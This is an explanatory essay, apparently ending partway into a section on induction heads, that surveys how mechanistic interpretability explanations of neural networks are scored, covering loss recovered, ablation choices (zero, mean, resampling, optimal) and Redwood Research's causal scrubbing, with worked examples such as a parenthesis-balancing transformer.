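# Measuring mechanistic understanding by compression, proof length and loss recovered

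## What understanding a network adds to predicting it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers look inside a network, propose an explanation of which parts compute what, and test it by experiment. Testing is hard because an explanation can match everything a network does and still describe a method the network does not use. Over the past few years, researchers have proposed several numerical measures of how good an explanation is, which differ a good deal in which qualities raise the score.

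### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes on the results, called activations. The activations change with every input, while the weights stay the same. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, computing the loss (a single number for how far the outputs are from the right answers), and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody writes down a method for the task. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

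For a language model, the loss is usually cross-entropy. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1, and a probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of about 10.

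KL divergence uses similar arithmetic to compare two sets of probabilities, without needing a right answer. For probabilities P and Q, it is the sum over all tokens of P × log(P/Q), and it is zero only if P and Q are identical. Suppose a network gives three candidate tokens, the first of which is right, the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a simplified version of the network gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both have a loss of exactly 1, but the KL divergence between them is 0.6 because they split the remaining probability differently between the two wrong tokens.

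Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every component adds its output to those numbers. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight a position should give to the others, then brings it a weighted sum of their information. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which come between the attention steps, transform each position separately. Because the components' outputs are added together, a researcher can split the final result into contributions and study what each one does.

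A circuit is a subset of these components, with the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. One much-studied circuit lets a small language model finish "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Single neurons are often poor units for describing circuits, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. One attempt to find better units is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, in the hope that each item will match one recognisable concept.

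### A table that predicts perfectly

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, few enough for a computer to try them all. The networks got 99.92% right on average.

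A table of one network's answers to every input predicts the network perfectly but explains almost nothing about how it works. A reader could search all 16.8 million rows without learning whether the network compares the numbers or has memorised combinations of them, or which weights to change to fix a mistake. The problem is worse when there are too many inputs to record. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has around 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, so any record of its behaviour covers only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs, and the record alone gives no basis for predicting the rest.

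Gross and colleagues also examined the inside of each network. They found that its single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to into the answer. This one-sentence description accounts for millions of rows in the table and suggests where errors are likely. Three copies of a number just below the maximum would together draw nearly nine-tenths as much attention as the maximum, so such inputs should be among the hard ones. The copying is also unreliable for numbers below about seven, which matters on roughly one input in 8,000. Someone with only the table could find the errors but would have no reason to expect them on particular inputs.

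Extrapolating from a partial record requires an assumption. *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, describes an experimenter who runs a network on a hundred of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimated average output of 1, on the assumption that the hundred inputs are representative. An estimator that requires a structural reason for any claim about untested inputs, and that started from an argument suggesting an average of 0, will revise its estimate only for the hundred tested inputs and give 100/2ⁿ. Sampling will probably give the better estimate if the inputs were drawn at random. But it provides only evidence that there is some reason for the pattern, without identifying the reason. One would want to know that reason if the network later received inputs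 from a different source.

The opposite way to predict perfectly and understand nothing is to keep a copy of the weights. The networks that pick the largest number have only 8,320 weights. Running the copy gives the right prediction on every input, recorded or not, and the copy omits no fact about the network. But the researcher had the weights from the start. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this position using the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis for information-processing systems: what the system computes and why, by what algorithm, and in what physical form. Researchers know the physical level of a neural network almost completely, and have to work from there to the other two. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression, in the sense that an explanation should use regularities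 to convey a lot briefly. They add that a zip file is also a compression and does not obviously help anyone understand the original.

A lookup table can sometimes be the right explanation, however. Some networks memorise facts, and if those facts are unrelated, there may be no better explanation than a list of them. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a table is good enough if no other explanation gives a lower total when its complexity is added to the surprise that remains in the behaviour. On that view, the table fails for the largest-number networks because another explanation gives a much lower total.

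### Same outputs, different method

Two programs can produce the same outputs by different methods. Quicksort picks one item, puts the smaller items on one side of it and the larger on the other, and then does the same to each side. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half, and interleaves the two sorted halves. Both put any list of numbers in the same order, so they are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input considered. A record of their outputs would show that both programs sort, but it would not be enough to predict what would happen if someone damaged the interleaving step, which only mergesort has.

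The words "every input considered" also matter, because two programs may agree on all the lists in a test and differ on others. An explanation checked only by its outputs on the test set therefore fits every program that produces those outputs, including the one that behaves worst on other inputs.

Real networks differ in this way. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks (which read their input one step at a time) to track whether the number of ones so far in a string was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then copied the activations of chosen units from a run on one input into a run on another, to test whether the output followed the copied units. The smallest set of units that determined the output more than 90% of the time had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They found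 similar variation on the Mary-and-John task, where GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI, needed three attention heads and five models of the same architecture needed two each. At a 95% threshold, even those five, which differ only in their random seed, varied, with some needing two heads and others three.

In an extreme case, He and colleagues built a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain with exactly the same relation between input and output at a chosen delay. No number of input-output trials at that delay can distinguish them, but recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which is which after about 17 trials.

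It is less clear how different two methods must be to count as different. The standard example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 8 + 6 = 2. Researchers had found networks that turn each number into an angle, add the angles and read off the result. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that networks of similar structure often learn another procedure, which uses the midpoint between two points on the circle, and sometimes run several imperfect copies of it in parallel. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues disputed that these were two algorithms. Across hundreds of circuits, they studied the shape traced out jointly by all the neurons in each learned representation. By that standard, both kinds of network do the same thing. The researchers agree about the networks' outputs but disagree about how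 much internal detail counts as part of an algorithm. Anyone designing a measure of explanations has to decide how much detail counts before using the measure to mark an explanation wrong.

Examining a network's internals does not guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough to list and test every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced the full network's outputs without error, and each circuit had several valid interpretations of what its neurons represented. When the researchers started from candidate algorithms instead, more than one passed the standard causal test perfectly, and the same algorithm fitted in more than one place in the network.

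### What to ask of an explanation

These cases suggest three separate demands on an explanation. The first is that it should be faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes. The literature uses "faithful" in a weak and a strong sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer also match the network's activations. Mergesort is a behaviourally faithful explanation of a program that runs quicksort, but not an explanatorily faithful one.

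An explanation should also be specific, meaning that it should give some detail about the inside of the network. "It outputs the largest number" is true of the networks that Gross and colleagues trained, but gives no such detail. A lack of specificity can be easy to miss. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses two explanations, one of which uses a positive input where the other uses its reciprocal. Each value determines the other, so a test that swaps in activations from inputs with the same value will change nothing, and both explanations will get a perfect score.

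Finally, an explanation must be short, which is harder the more specific it is. A full copy of the weights is as faithful and specific as possible, and fails only because it is as long as the network it explains. The account of the attention head that favours larger numbers is short because it leaves out small irregularities in the weights, and whether it leaves out too much is a matter of degree.

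Until recently, researchers settled such matters case by case. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, criticized the field's reliance on ad hoc tests. In one of its examples, a study of where GPT-2 stores facts, researchers replaced some activations and the model then acted as though the edited fact were true. Another example, a study of attention heads that continue repeated patterns, offered six different lines of evidence. Tests like these may be sound, but judging them requires a deep understanding of both the network and the explanation. That does not scale to larger networks or to automated searches through candidate explanations, which need a score to improve. Such tests also don't help much when explanations conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a case in which two teams working on the same algorithmic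 task published explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but were inconsistent with each other.

Loss recovered is meant to measure faithfulness. An experimenter keeps only the explained structure and measures the share of the network's advantage over a baseline that remains. Description length is meant to measure brevity without rewarding omission, so it counts the bits needed to state both an explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained. Proof length is meant to measure how much work an explanation saves, based on how much it shortens a proof that the network performs at least at a given level, compared with checking every input. Mechanistic estimates are meant to test whether an explanation captures the reasons for a network's average behaviour, based on whether someone can work out that average from the weights without sampling outputs. None of the four scores specificity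 on its own, so an explanation as vague as "it sorts" could do well on a test of loss recovered.

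## Loss recovered and the choice of ablation

Loss recovered compares three losses, all averaged over the same data. The original loss is that of the untouched network. The spliced loss is that of the network when an experimenter keeps only the explained structure. The baseline loss is that of the network when the experimenter destroys the structure altogether. The score is

loss recovered = (baseline loss − spliced loss) / (baseline loss − original loss).

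An explanation that doesn't increase the network's loss scores 100%, and one that does no better than the baseline scores 0%. Experimenters destroy a structure by ablation, which means replacing the output of part of the network with something uninformative. The score depends heavily on which of several ablation methods they use.

### Splicing in a sparse autoencoder

An SAE explains the activations at one site in a network, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the usual way to score one:

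1. Run the language model on some text as far as the chosen site, and take the activation there.
2. Encode it. The SAE subtracts a fixed offset, multiplies by a matrix, adds another offset and sets negative results to zero. This gives one coefficient for each item in the dictionary, and most of the coefficients are zero.
3. Decode it. Multiply each dictionary item by its coefficient, add up the results and put the first offset back.
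4. Put this reconstruction in place of the original activation and run the remaining layers as normal.
5. Average the cross-entropy over many tokens to get the spliced loss. Do the same with the activation left alone for the original loss, and with the activation set to zero for the baseline.

Splicing discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the score tests whether the later layers need the discarded part to predict the next token. The squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction doesn't test this, because a small error in a direction the later layers rely on can increase the loss more than a large error elsewhere.

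The standard training method introduces some error because it minimises the squared distance plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, but it also shrinks the rest. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give an example with one dictionary item whose true coefficient is 1. With a penalty of weight 1, training minimises (1 − f)² + f, and the best value of f is one half. Loss recovered reflects how much this shrinkage harms the language model's performance. It does not measure how many items are active, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues also report the average number.

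### Dependence on the baseline

Suppose a language model has a loss of 3.0 and splicing in an SAE raises it to 3.2. If zero ablation gives a baseline of 10.0, the SAE recovers 6.8 of the 7.0 difference, or 97%. If a gentler ablation gives a baseline of 4.0, the same SAE recovers 0.8 of the 1.0 difference, or 80%. A much worse SAE with a spliced loss of 4.0 would score 86% against the higher baseline and 0% against the lower one.

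A loss of 10.0 (in natural logarithms) is close to what a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would get by guessing uniformly. Most of the drop from there to 3.0 is easy to achieve, since just predicting words by their frequency lowers the loss a great deal. An SAE measured from such a baseline gets credit for preserving all of that easy improvement. The baseline also depends on where the ablation is done. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far, while zeroing the output of one MLP removes only that MLP's contribution. Percentages from different sites are therefore not comparable, even in the same model.

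Redwood Research used a baseline with shuffled labels. It called the percentage of loss recovered "not very meaningful as a fraction" and treated it as an aid to comparing losses. The percentage can exceed 100% if the spliced network does better than the original, or be negative if the spliced network does worse than the baseline.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure that needs no ablation baseline. It is the training compute a language model would need to reach the spliced loss, as a fraction of the original model's training compute. Loss falls fairly predictably as compute grows, so a developer that has trained a series of similar models can estimate this fraction from the trend. When the researchers substituted the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million dictionary items into OpenAI's GPT-4, the resulting loss corresponded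 to 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss when measured against zero ablation.

In the illustrative example, both figures can be correct at once. If cutting training compute tenfold raised the loss by 0.2, a spliced loss of 3.2 would correspond to 10% of the compute, whichever baseline was used. But restating the loss as compute requires a series of smaller models, which few people outside the company that trained the model have.

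*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) still uses the older form, reporting loss recovered against zero ablation as one of its three main metrics. On the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, an SAE with 293 times fewer learned decoder values than a full-size one kept 84% of the full-size SAE's loss recovered. This is a larger sacrifice than the percentage suggests. With the illustrative baseline of 10.0 and a full-size SAE at 3.2, keeping 84% would raise the spliced loss from 3.2 to about 4.3.

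### Four kinds of ablation

For an SAE, the choice of ablation affects the score only through the baseline. For a circuit explanation, it also affects the spliced loss, because the experimenter has to ablate every component outside the circuit. A more damaging ablation then raises the baseline, which raises the score, but it also raises the spliced loss, which lowers the score.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. It tests the claim that the network can work without any contribution from that component. This is a strong claim, because later layers may depend on a constant that the component supplies, even if its output carries no information about the particular input.

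Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over some set of inputs. This keeps the constant part of the output and tests the claim that the variation around it doesn't matter. The claim depends on which inputs are averaged. An average over prompts like the Mary-and-John sentence preserves whatever those prompts have in common, including the fact that a name should come next, while an average over ordinary web text mostly loses that information.

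Resampling ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input. If the component is irrelevant to the task, swapping in this real but unrelated activation should make no difference.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson ask instead how well the network could do without any information from the component. Their optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss, measured as distance from the intact network's outputs. They find this constant by gradient descent.

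Optimal ablation never raises the loss more than zero ablation, mean ablation or resampling does. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component's output is fixed at a. Zero ablation gives g(0), and mean ablation gives g at the component's mean output. Resampling gives the average of g over the outputs that the component produces on different inputs. Optimal ablation gives the minimum of g, and no value or average of g can be lower than that.

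### Objections to zero and mean ablation

Redwood Research prefers resampling, and has three objections to the use of zero or mean ablation for testing whether a component matters.

Ablation can produce activations that never occur when the network runs normally. For example, if a component's usual outputs lie on a ring, their mean lies in the empty middle. Training doesn't constrain how later layers respond to such activations, so the ablated network may perform worse or better than it should for reasons unrelated to the component's role.

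A related objection is that mean ablation affects measured performance unpredictably. Redwood Research imagines a network that estimates a number and gives larger answers when one irrelevant component is fixed at its mean. Ablating that component worsens performance on data where the network usually guesses too high, which makes the component look useful, and improves performance on data where it usually guesses too low.

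The remaining objection is that a fixed value removes variation the network depends on. Suppose a network normally uses components M1 and M2, but has learned to fall back on M3 when M2 is switched off. Fixing M2 at zero triggers the fallback, so performance barely drops and M2 looks irrelevant. If M2 is resampled instead, it still appears to be working but carries information about the wrong input, so performance falls.

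Redwood Research called the last example somewhat unrealistic, but language models do have backups of this kind. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tries to find the backup attention heads in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. It scores each ranking of heads on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone worked poorly, scoring 0.603 under zero ablation, 0.691 under resampling and 0.753 under mean ablation. A ranking based on conditional ablation scored at least 0.94 under every replacement rule the paper tried. Changing which heads were ablated together helped reveal the backups much more than changing the replacement rule did, and resampling was not the best replacement rule.

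Li and Janson's results also complicate the case for resampling. They distinguish deletion, which removes information the network needed, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or receives contradictory signals. All four ablations delete everything the component conveyed about the input, so any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing. On the Mary-and-John task, for the median component, the loss increase under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the increase under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance came from spoofing, and spoofing accounted for a larger share of the damage under resampling than under mean ablation.

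The spoofing caused by resampling is a drawback when measuring how much information a component supplies. It may be useful when testing the claim that a component is irrelevant, since a network that ignores the component shouldn't be affected by it.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, defend mean ablation for practical use. They trained transformers in which most weights are zero. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with the rest of the network fixed at its mean activation over the training data. They concede that this is a weaker test than resampling, which was much harder for their circuits to pass. But they argue that unnatural activations matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant parts. In that case the activations should hurt performance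 much more often than help it, and any unpredictable effects would also tend to make circuits look worse than they are. To guard against the loss of variation, they also ablated the circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact, and found that performance collapsed.

They also found a problem with resampling activations from a matched prompt. In one task, the model must decide whether a variable holds a set or a string, and the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations within a pair leaves the name unchanged, so the test misses the part of the circuit that copies the name to the end of the prompt. In their early experiments, circuits scored well on this test much more easily but were less complete. Resampling from a nearly identical prompt can therefore be a lenient test, unlike resampling from a broad set of inputs, which is harsh.

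### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. The studies differed in the replacement value, how finely they divided the network, whether they ablated components or the connections between them, and which token positions they ablated. They also differed in whether they ablated the circuit or everything outside it, and in whether they started from a normal input and destroyed information or started from an altered input and restored it.

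The Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small originally scored 87%, meaning that the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name over the wrong one when the heads outside the circuit were mean-ablated. This preference was measured in the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. But the circuit's discoverers had defined it as a set of connections. Ablating heads leaves every connection between the retained heads in place, including those the circuit excludes, so the 87% was the score of a larger circuit than the one they described. The post *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* reports that ablating the excluded connections gives a score of nearly 150%, and that scores on some individual prompts exceed 10,000%.

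Smaller choices also affected the score. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts gave higher scores than dividing one average by the other. The score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, possibly because a mean over a few prompts still pushes the model towards particular wrong names.

Miller and colleagues found a starker contrast in a circuit that recalls which of three sports a famous player plays. The original study had tested the circuit with mean ablation, but under resampling its accuracy fell to zero. The replacement activations always came from a prompt about a player of a different sport, so they steered the model towards a wrong answer. Mean ablation of the whole model leaves it guessing, with an accuracy of about 33%. The result doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the model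 recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit.

Miller and colleagues found that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation used. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had defined the true circuit by zero ablation, searched for it with methods based on resampling, and concluded that three search methods performed imperfectly. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both and ablated connections throughout, all three methods recovered the circuit exactly. They concluded that an ablation partly defines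 the task a circuit is supposed to perform.

Researchers also use these scores to choose between circuits, but the ranking can depend on the ablation. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped some parts of published circuits for the same number of outside parts, producing many circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by its KL divergence from the intact model, then checked its answers on new prompts. On the Greater-Than task, where the model must complete a span of years with a later year, the circuit with the better score gave worse answers in 4.4% of pairs under resampling, 6.2% under mean ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation. In the misranked pairs under zero ablation, the better-scoring circuit was about 26 percentage points worse on average.

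Zero ablation was not always the least reliable. In comparisons between the published Mary-and-John circuit and its altered versions, the error rate was 3.9% under zero ablation and 33.9% under mean ablation. The comparison of ablation methods also somewhat favours resampling, because Geng and colleagues used resampling to decide which circuit gave better answers. Even so, among circuits found by four automated search methods, the worse circuit got the better score under resampling in 13% to 24% of pairs. Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the altered inputs that retained components receive from ablated ones, which stop them computing what they would in the intact model. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 misrankings that they selected for the test.

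Some findings depend less on the choice of ablation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated circuits for six tasks in five language models and measured the drop in accuracy. At their main settings, the drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and MLPs, and their conclusions held under both. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) ablated the heads that let a model learn from examples to add one to every sum. The model went back to ordinary addition under zero ablation, mean ablation and a method tailored to each input. Both studies ablated a structure and kept the rest of the network. Keeping a circuit and ablating everything else replaces far more activations, so the replacement values can affect the result more.

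### What researchers report now

Papers from 2025 and 2026 use different kinds of ablation. Li and Subramani use zero ablation for their main results and mean ablation as a check, while *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models adapt to languages with little training data, does the reverse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation and a version of the loss-recovered formula with the fully ablated network as the baseline. Geng and colleagues treat resampling as the standard protocol, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses it to test whether a circuit is sufficient for a task.

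Papers now commonly report other tests alongside the main score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests the circuit alone and also the network without the circuit, which should perform about as badly as a fully ablated network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all of its random sets. Such comparisons help because they use the same ablation method throughout, so a lenient method raises the random sets' scores too.

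The paired tests can also disagree. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, one way of selecting heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave the highest accuracy on several languages when the researchers zeroed all the other heads. Yet zeroing the selected heads did much less damage than zeroing the heads in the paper's own circuit. The researchers suggest that the high score may reflect redundancy, or the removal of heads that had been interfering with the task.

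## Causal scrubbing: testing a whole explanation at once

Keeping a circuit and ablating everything else tests which components matter, but not what they compute. A circuit for the Mary-and-John task gets the same score whether the researcher's description of each head's job is right or wrong. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, tests the descriptions too. It is a form of resampling ablation in which the replacement input must often be equivalent to the original under the explanation.

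### The three parts of a hypothesis

The researcher first draws the network as a computational graph, a diagram whose nodes are computations and whose arrows show which results feed into which. They may then rewrite the graph in any way that leaves its output unchanged on every input in the dataset. Common rewrites include splitting the residual stream into the contributions of separate heads and grouping together everything that seems irrelevant.

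The researcher then draws a second, simpler graph, called the interpretation. Each of its nodes computes something a person can name, such as whether the first number is above 3. Finally, a correspondence matches each interpretation node with a different node of the network's graph. If one interpretation node feeds into another, an arrow must also connect the matching network nodes. Network nodes without a match are irrelevant under the hypothesis.

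When a researcher matches a head with "is the first number above 3?", the test relies only on the claim that the head's activations on any two inputs with the same answer are interchangeable. The correspondence doesn't include a rule for translating activations into answers, so the researcher doesn't need to know which activations mean yes.

The network's graph usually includes the loss calculation, and each input comes with its correct label. The target of the explanation is then the network's average loss on a dataset, not its output on each input.

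### Two kinds of swap

Redwood Research illustrates the method with a small network that receives three numbers and a label. Components A, B and C process the numbers, and D combines their results. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is above 3, B computes whether the second is, and D computes whether at least one of them is, and that the third number and component C don't matter.

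For each component, the hypothesis allows activations to be swapped between equivalent inputs. Both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) have a first number above 3, so A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other. D's activations can also be swapped, since both inputs have at least one of the first two numbers above 3. B's activations can't be swapped, because the second numbers are 6 and 0, and only 6 is above 3.

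The hypothesis also allows the experimenter to replace anything irrelevant. Only the first number should matter to A, so the experimenter can change the second and third numbers A receives without changing B's copies. C can run on any input.

The algorithm combines both kinds of swap, working back from the output. With made-up numbers, one run might go as follows:

1. Pick a random reference input, such as (5, 6, 7) with the label "true". Keep the label for the end.
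2. At least one of the first two numbers is above 3, so pick another random input of which that is true, such as (8, 0, 4). For this input, A's answer should be yes and B's should be no.
3. For A, pick a random input whose first number is above 3, such as (9, 1, 2). Keep only the 9, and take the other two numbers from an unrelated input, such as (0, 7, 3). Run A on (9, 7, 3).
4. For B, pick a random input whose second number is not above 3, such as (6, 2, 5). Keep only the 2, and take the rest from another unrelated input, such as (4, 8, 6). Run B on (4, 2, 6).
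5. Run C on any random input, such as (1, 3, 9).
6. Give the three activations to D, and compute the loss against the label "true".

No component has run on the reference input, and no two have run on the same input. If the hypothesis is right, D should still output "true", because A's activation still means yes. The experimenter repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the results to get the scrubbed loss. If the hypothesis is accurate, the scrubbed loss should be close to the network's own loss.

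In larger networks, one component can affect the output by several routes. The algorithm makes a separate copy of the component for each route and gives each copy its own inputs. This lets a researcher test whether an attention head affects one later head and not another. It also takes a lot of computation, since the number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

### Why all the swaps happen at once

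Making all the permitted swaps at once can reveal errors that testing them one at a time would miss. If the hypothesis wrongly leaves out both a head and its backup, resampling either one alone may do little damage, but resampling both removes the information. If the hypothesis were right, any combination of permitted swaps would be harmless, so making them all together tests an especially strong prediction.

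Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later concluded in a comment on the Redwood Research post that something simpler would not have been enough, because he couldn't see how else to get a single number for a whole explanation.

A theorem in Redwood Research's appendix shows that scrubbing makes the inputs to different parts of the network as random and as unrelated to each other as the hypothesis allows. For each node of the interpretation, scrubbing preserves the combinations of values that the node receives in normal runs, and how often each occurs. Of all the ways to choose inputs for the different copies that meet this condition, scrubbing has the highest entropy, which means its choices are the least predictable. Shlegeris describes scrubbing less formally, as a measure of how good the model would be if it could use only the correlations named in the explanation.

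Requiring swapped inputs to agree exactly also limits what the method can test. If a component represents a continuous quantity, such as a length, the method doesn't allow swapping two inputs with nearly equal lengths, even though a researcher would expect the swap to be almost harmless. Redwood Research acknowledged that requiring exact agreement was inconsistent with accepting hypotheses that preserved performance only approximately. The method also needs the dataset to contain other inputs that agree. If a hypothesis depends on a certain first name appearing at three particular positions in a text and a certain surname at the next three, the dataset may contain only one such text, which leaves nothing to swap. A wrong hypothesis can also sometimes pass the test.

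### The parenthesis checker

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The network has three layers with two attention heads each. On randomly generated strings, its accuracy is 99.99% and its loss is 0.0003.

A string is balanced if it has as many opening parentheses as closing ones and never closes one that isn't open. Based on earlier work, the researchers believed that the network tests these conditions separately. They thought that one head in the second layer and one in the third check that the counts are equal, and that the other head in the third layer checks the nesting depth throughout the string. A hypothesis with just these claims recovered 88% of the loss. When they added the claim that the two counting heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis, the score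 rose to 93%. The researchers could not have told from the 88% score alone that a check was missing.

They then made more detailed claims about how the heads get their information. For each position, a head in the first layer computes the share of opening parentheses among all parentheses from there to the end of the string. If the share for the whole string is one half, the string has as many opening parentheses as closing ones. A share above one half at any later position means that some opening parenthesis never closes.

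To test how the network stores this share, they split the first-layer head's output into a predicted vector, which depended only on the share, and a remainder. They then swapped the remainders freely between inputs. The loss was almost the same as in a version that left the output whole, which suggests that their prediction was about right.

The depth check was harder to explain. Under the detailed hypothesis, each position passes or fails separately, so scrubbing gives the depth-checking head input from a different random string at every position. If even one of the dozens of positions wrongly signals a failure, the head can reject a balanced string. The first version recovered 77% of the loss, and the average loss on balanced strings was 3.61. The first-layer head also attends somewhat to earlier positions, and correcting the interpretation to include this raised the score to 84%.

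The final hypothesis, which included the detailed claims about both checks, recovered 72% of the loss. A single scrubbed run could combine material from up to 51 strings.

### Shuffled labels and constant guesses

These percentages depend on a baseline loss of 4.30, which Redwood Research computed by randomly shuffling the correct labels among the network's outputs. The network still gives its usual answers, but they are now unrelated to the strings it is judged on.

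This is much worse than guessing. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a shuffled label matches the network's answer 61% of the time by chance. On the other 39%, the network gives the wrong answer a high probability. The loss on those strings must be around 11 to produce an average of 4.30, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of less than one in 50,000.

A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would do far better. Its loss would be

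−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) = 0.573,

and on the shuffled-label scale it would score (4.30 − 0.573) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or about 87%.

| What produces the answers | Average loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original network | 0.0003 | 100% |
| Broad claims, including the check on the first parenthesis | about 0.3 | 93% |
| Broad claims, without that check | about 0.5 | 88% |
| A constant 26% guess | 0.573 | 87% |
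| Broad claims with details of the depth check | about 0.7 | 84% |
| Details of both checks | 1.22 | 72% |
| The original network with shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% |

The final hypothesis therefore did worse than a constant guess that uses no information about the string, and the original broad claims did only slightly better. With that guess as the baseline, the final hypothesis's 72% would become about −113%, and the original claims' 93% would become about 47%.

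When this came up in discussion, the researchers agreed that they should probably have included the comparison, but maintained that the explanation was still meaningful. The network is very confident and remains so when scrubbed, so it incurs a large loss wherever the swaps lead to a wrong answer. The constant guess is never confident, so it avoids such large losses. The researchers expected that a simple rescaling of the scrubbed network's outputs to reduce its overconfidence would do much better than the constant guess, but they did not report having tried it.

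One of their intermediate results supports this defence. The version with details of the counting check alone had a loss of 0.56, almost the same as the constant guess's loss, but it classified 87% of the strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". So a scrubbed network can retain a lot of information about the strings and still have a loss no better than a constant's.

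There is also a reason to use shuffled labels. Redwood Research wanted to explain why the network makes its guesses. Someone with no idea why could only propose that its outputs are unrelated to its inputs, and scrubbing that hypothesis gives exactly the shuffled-label loss. A constant guess doesn't correspond to any claim about this network, which never gives such an answer. But this justifies only the zero point of the scale, and doesn't make 72% a good score. Most readers would assume that an explanation that recovers 72% of the loss beats one that contains no information. One critic in the discussion was willing to accept numbers worse than a constant guess, but thought others shouldn't be expected to care about them without very extensive justification.

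### Induction heads

The other application concerned induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, an induction head attends to the "ley" that followed it before, and the model predicts "ley".

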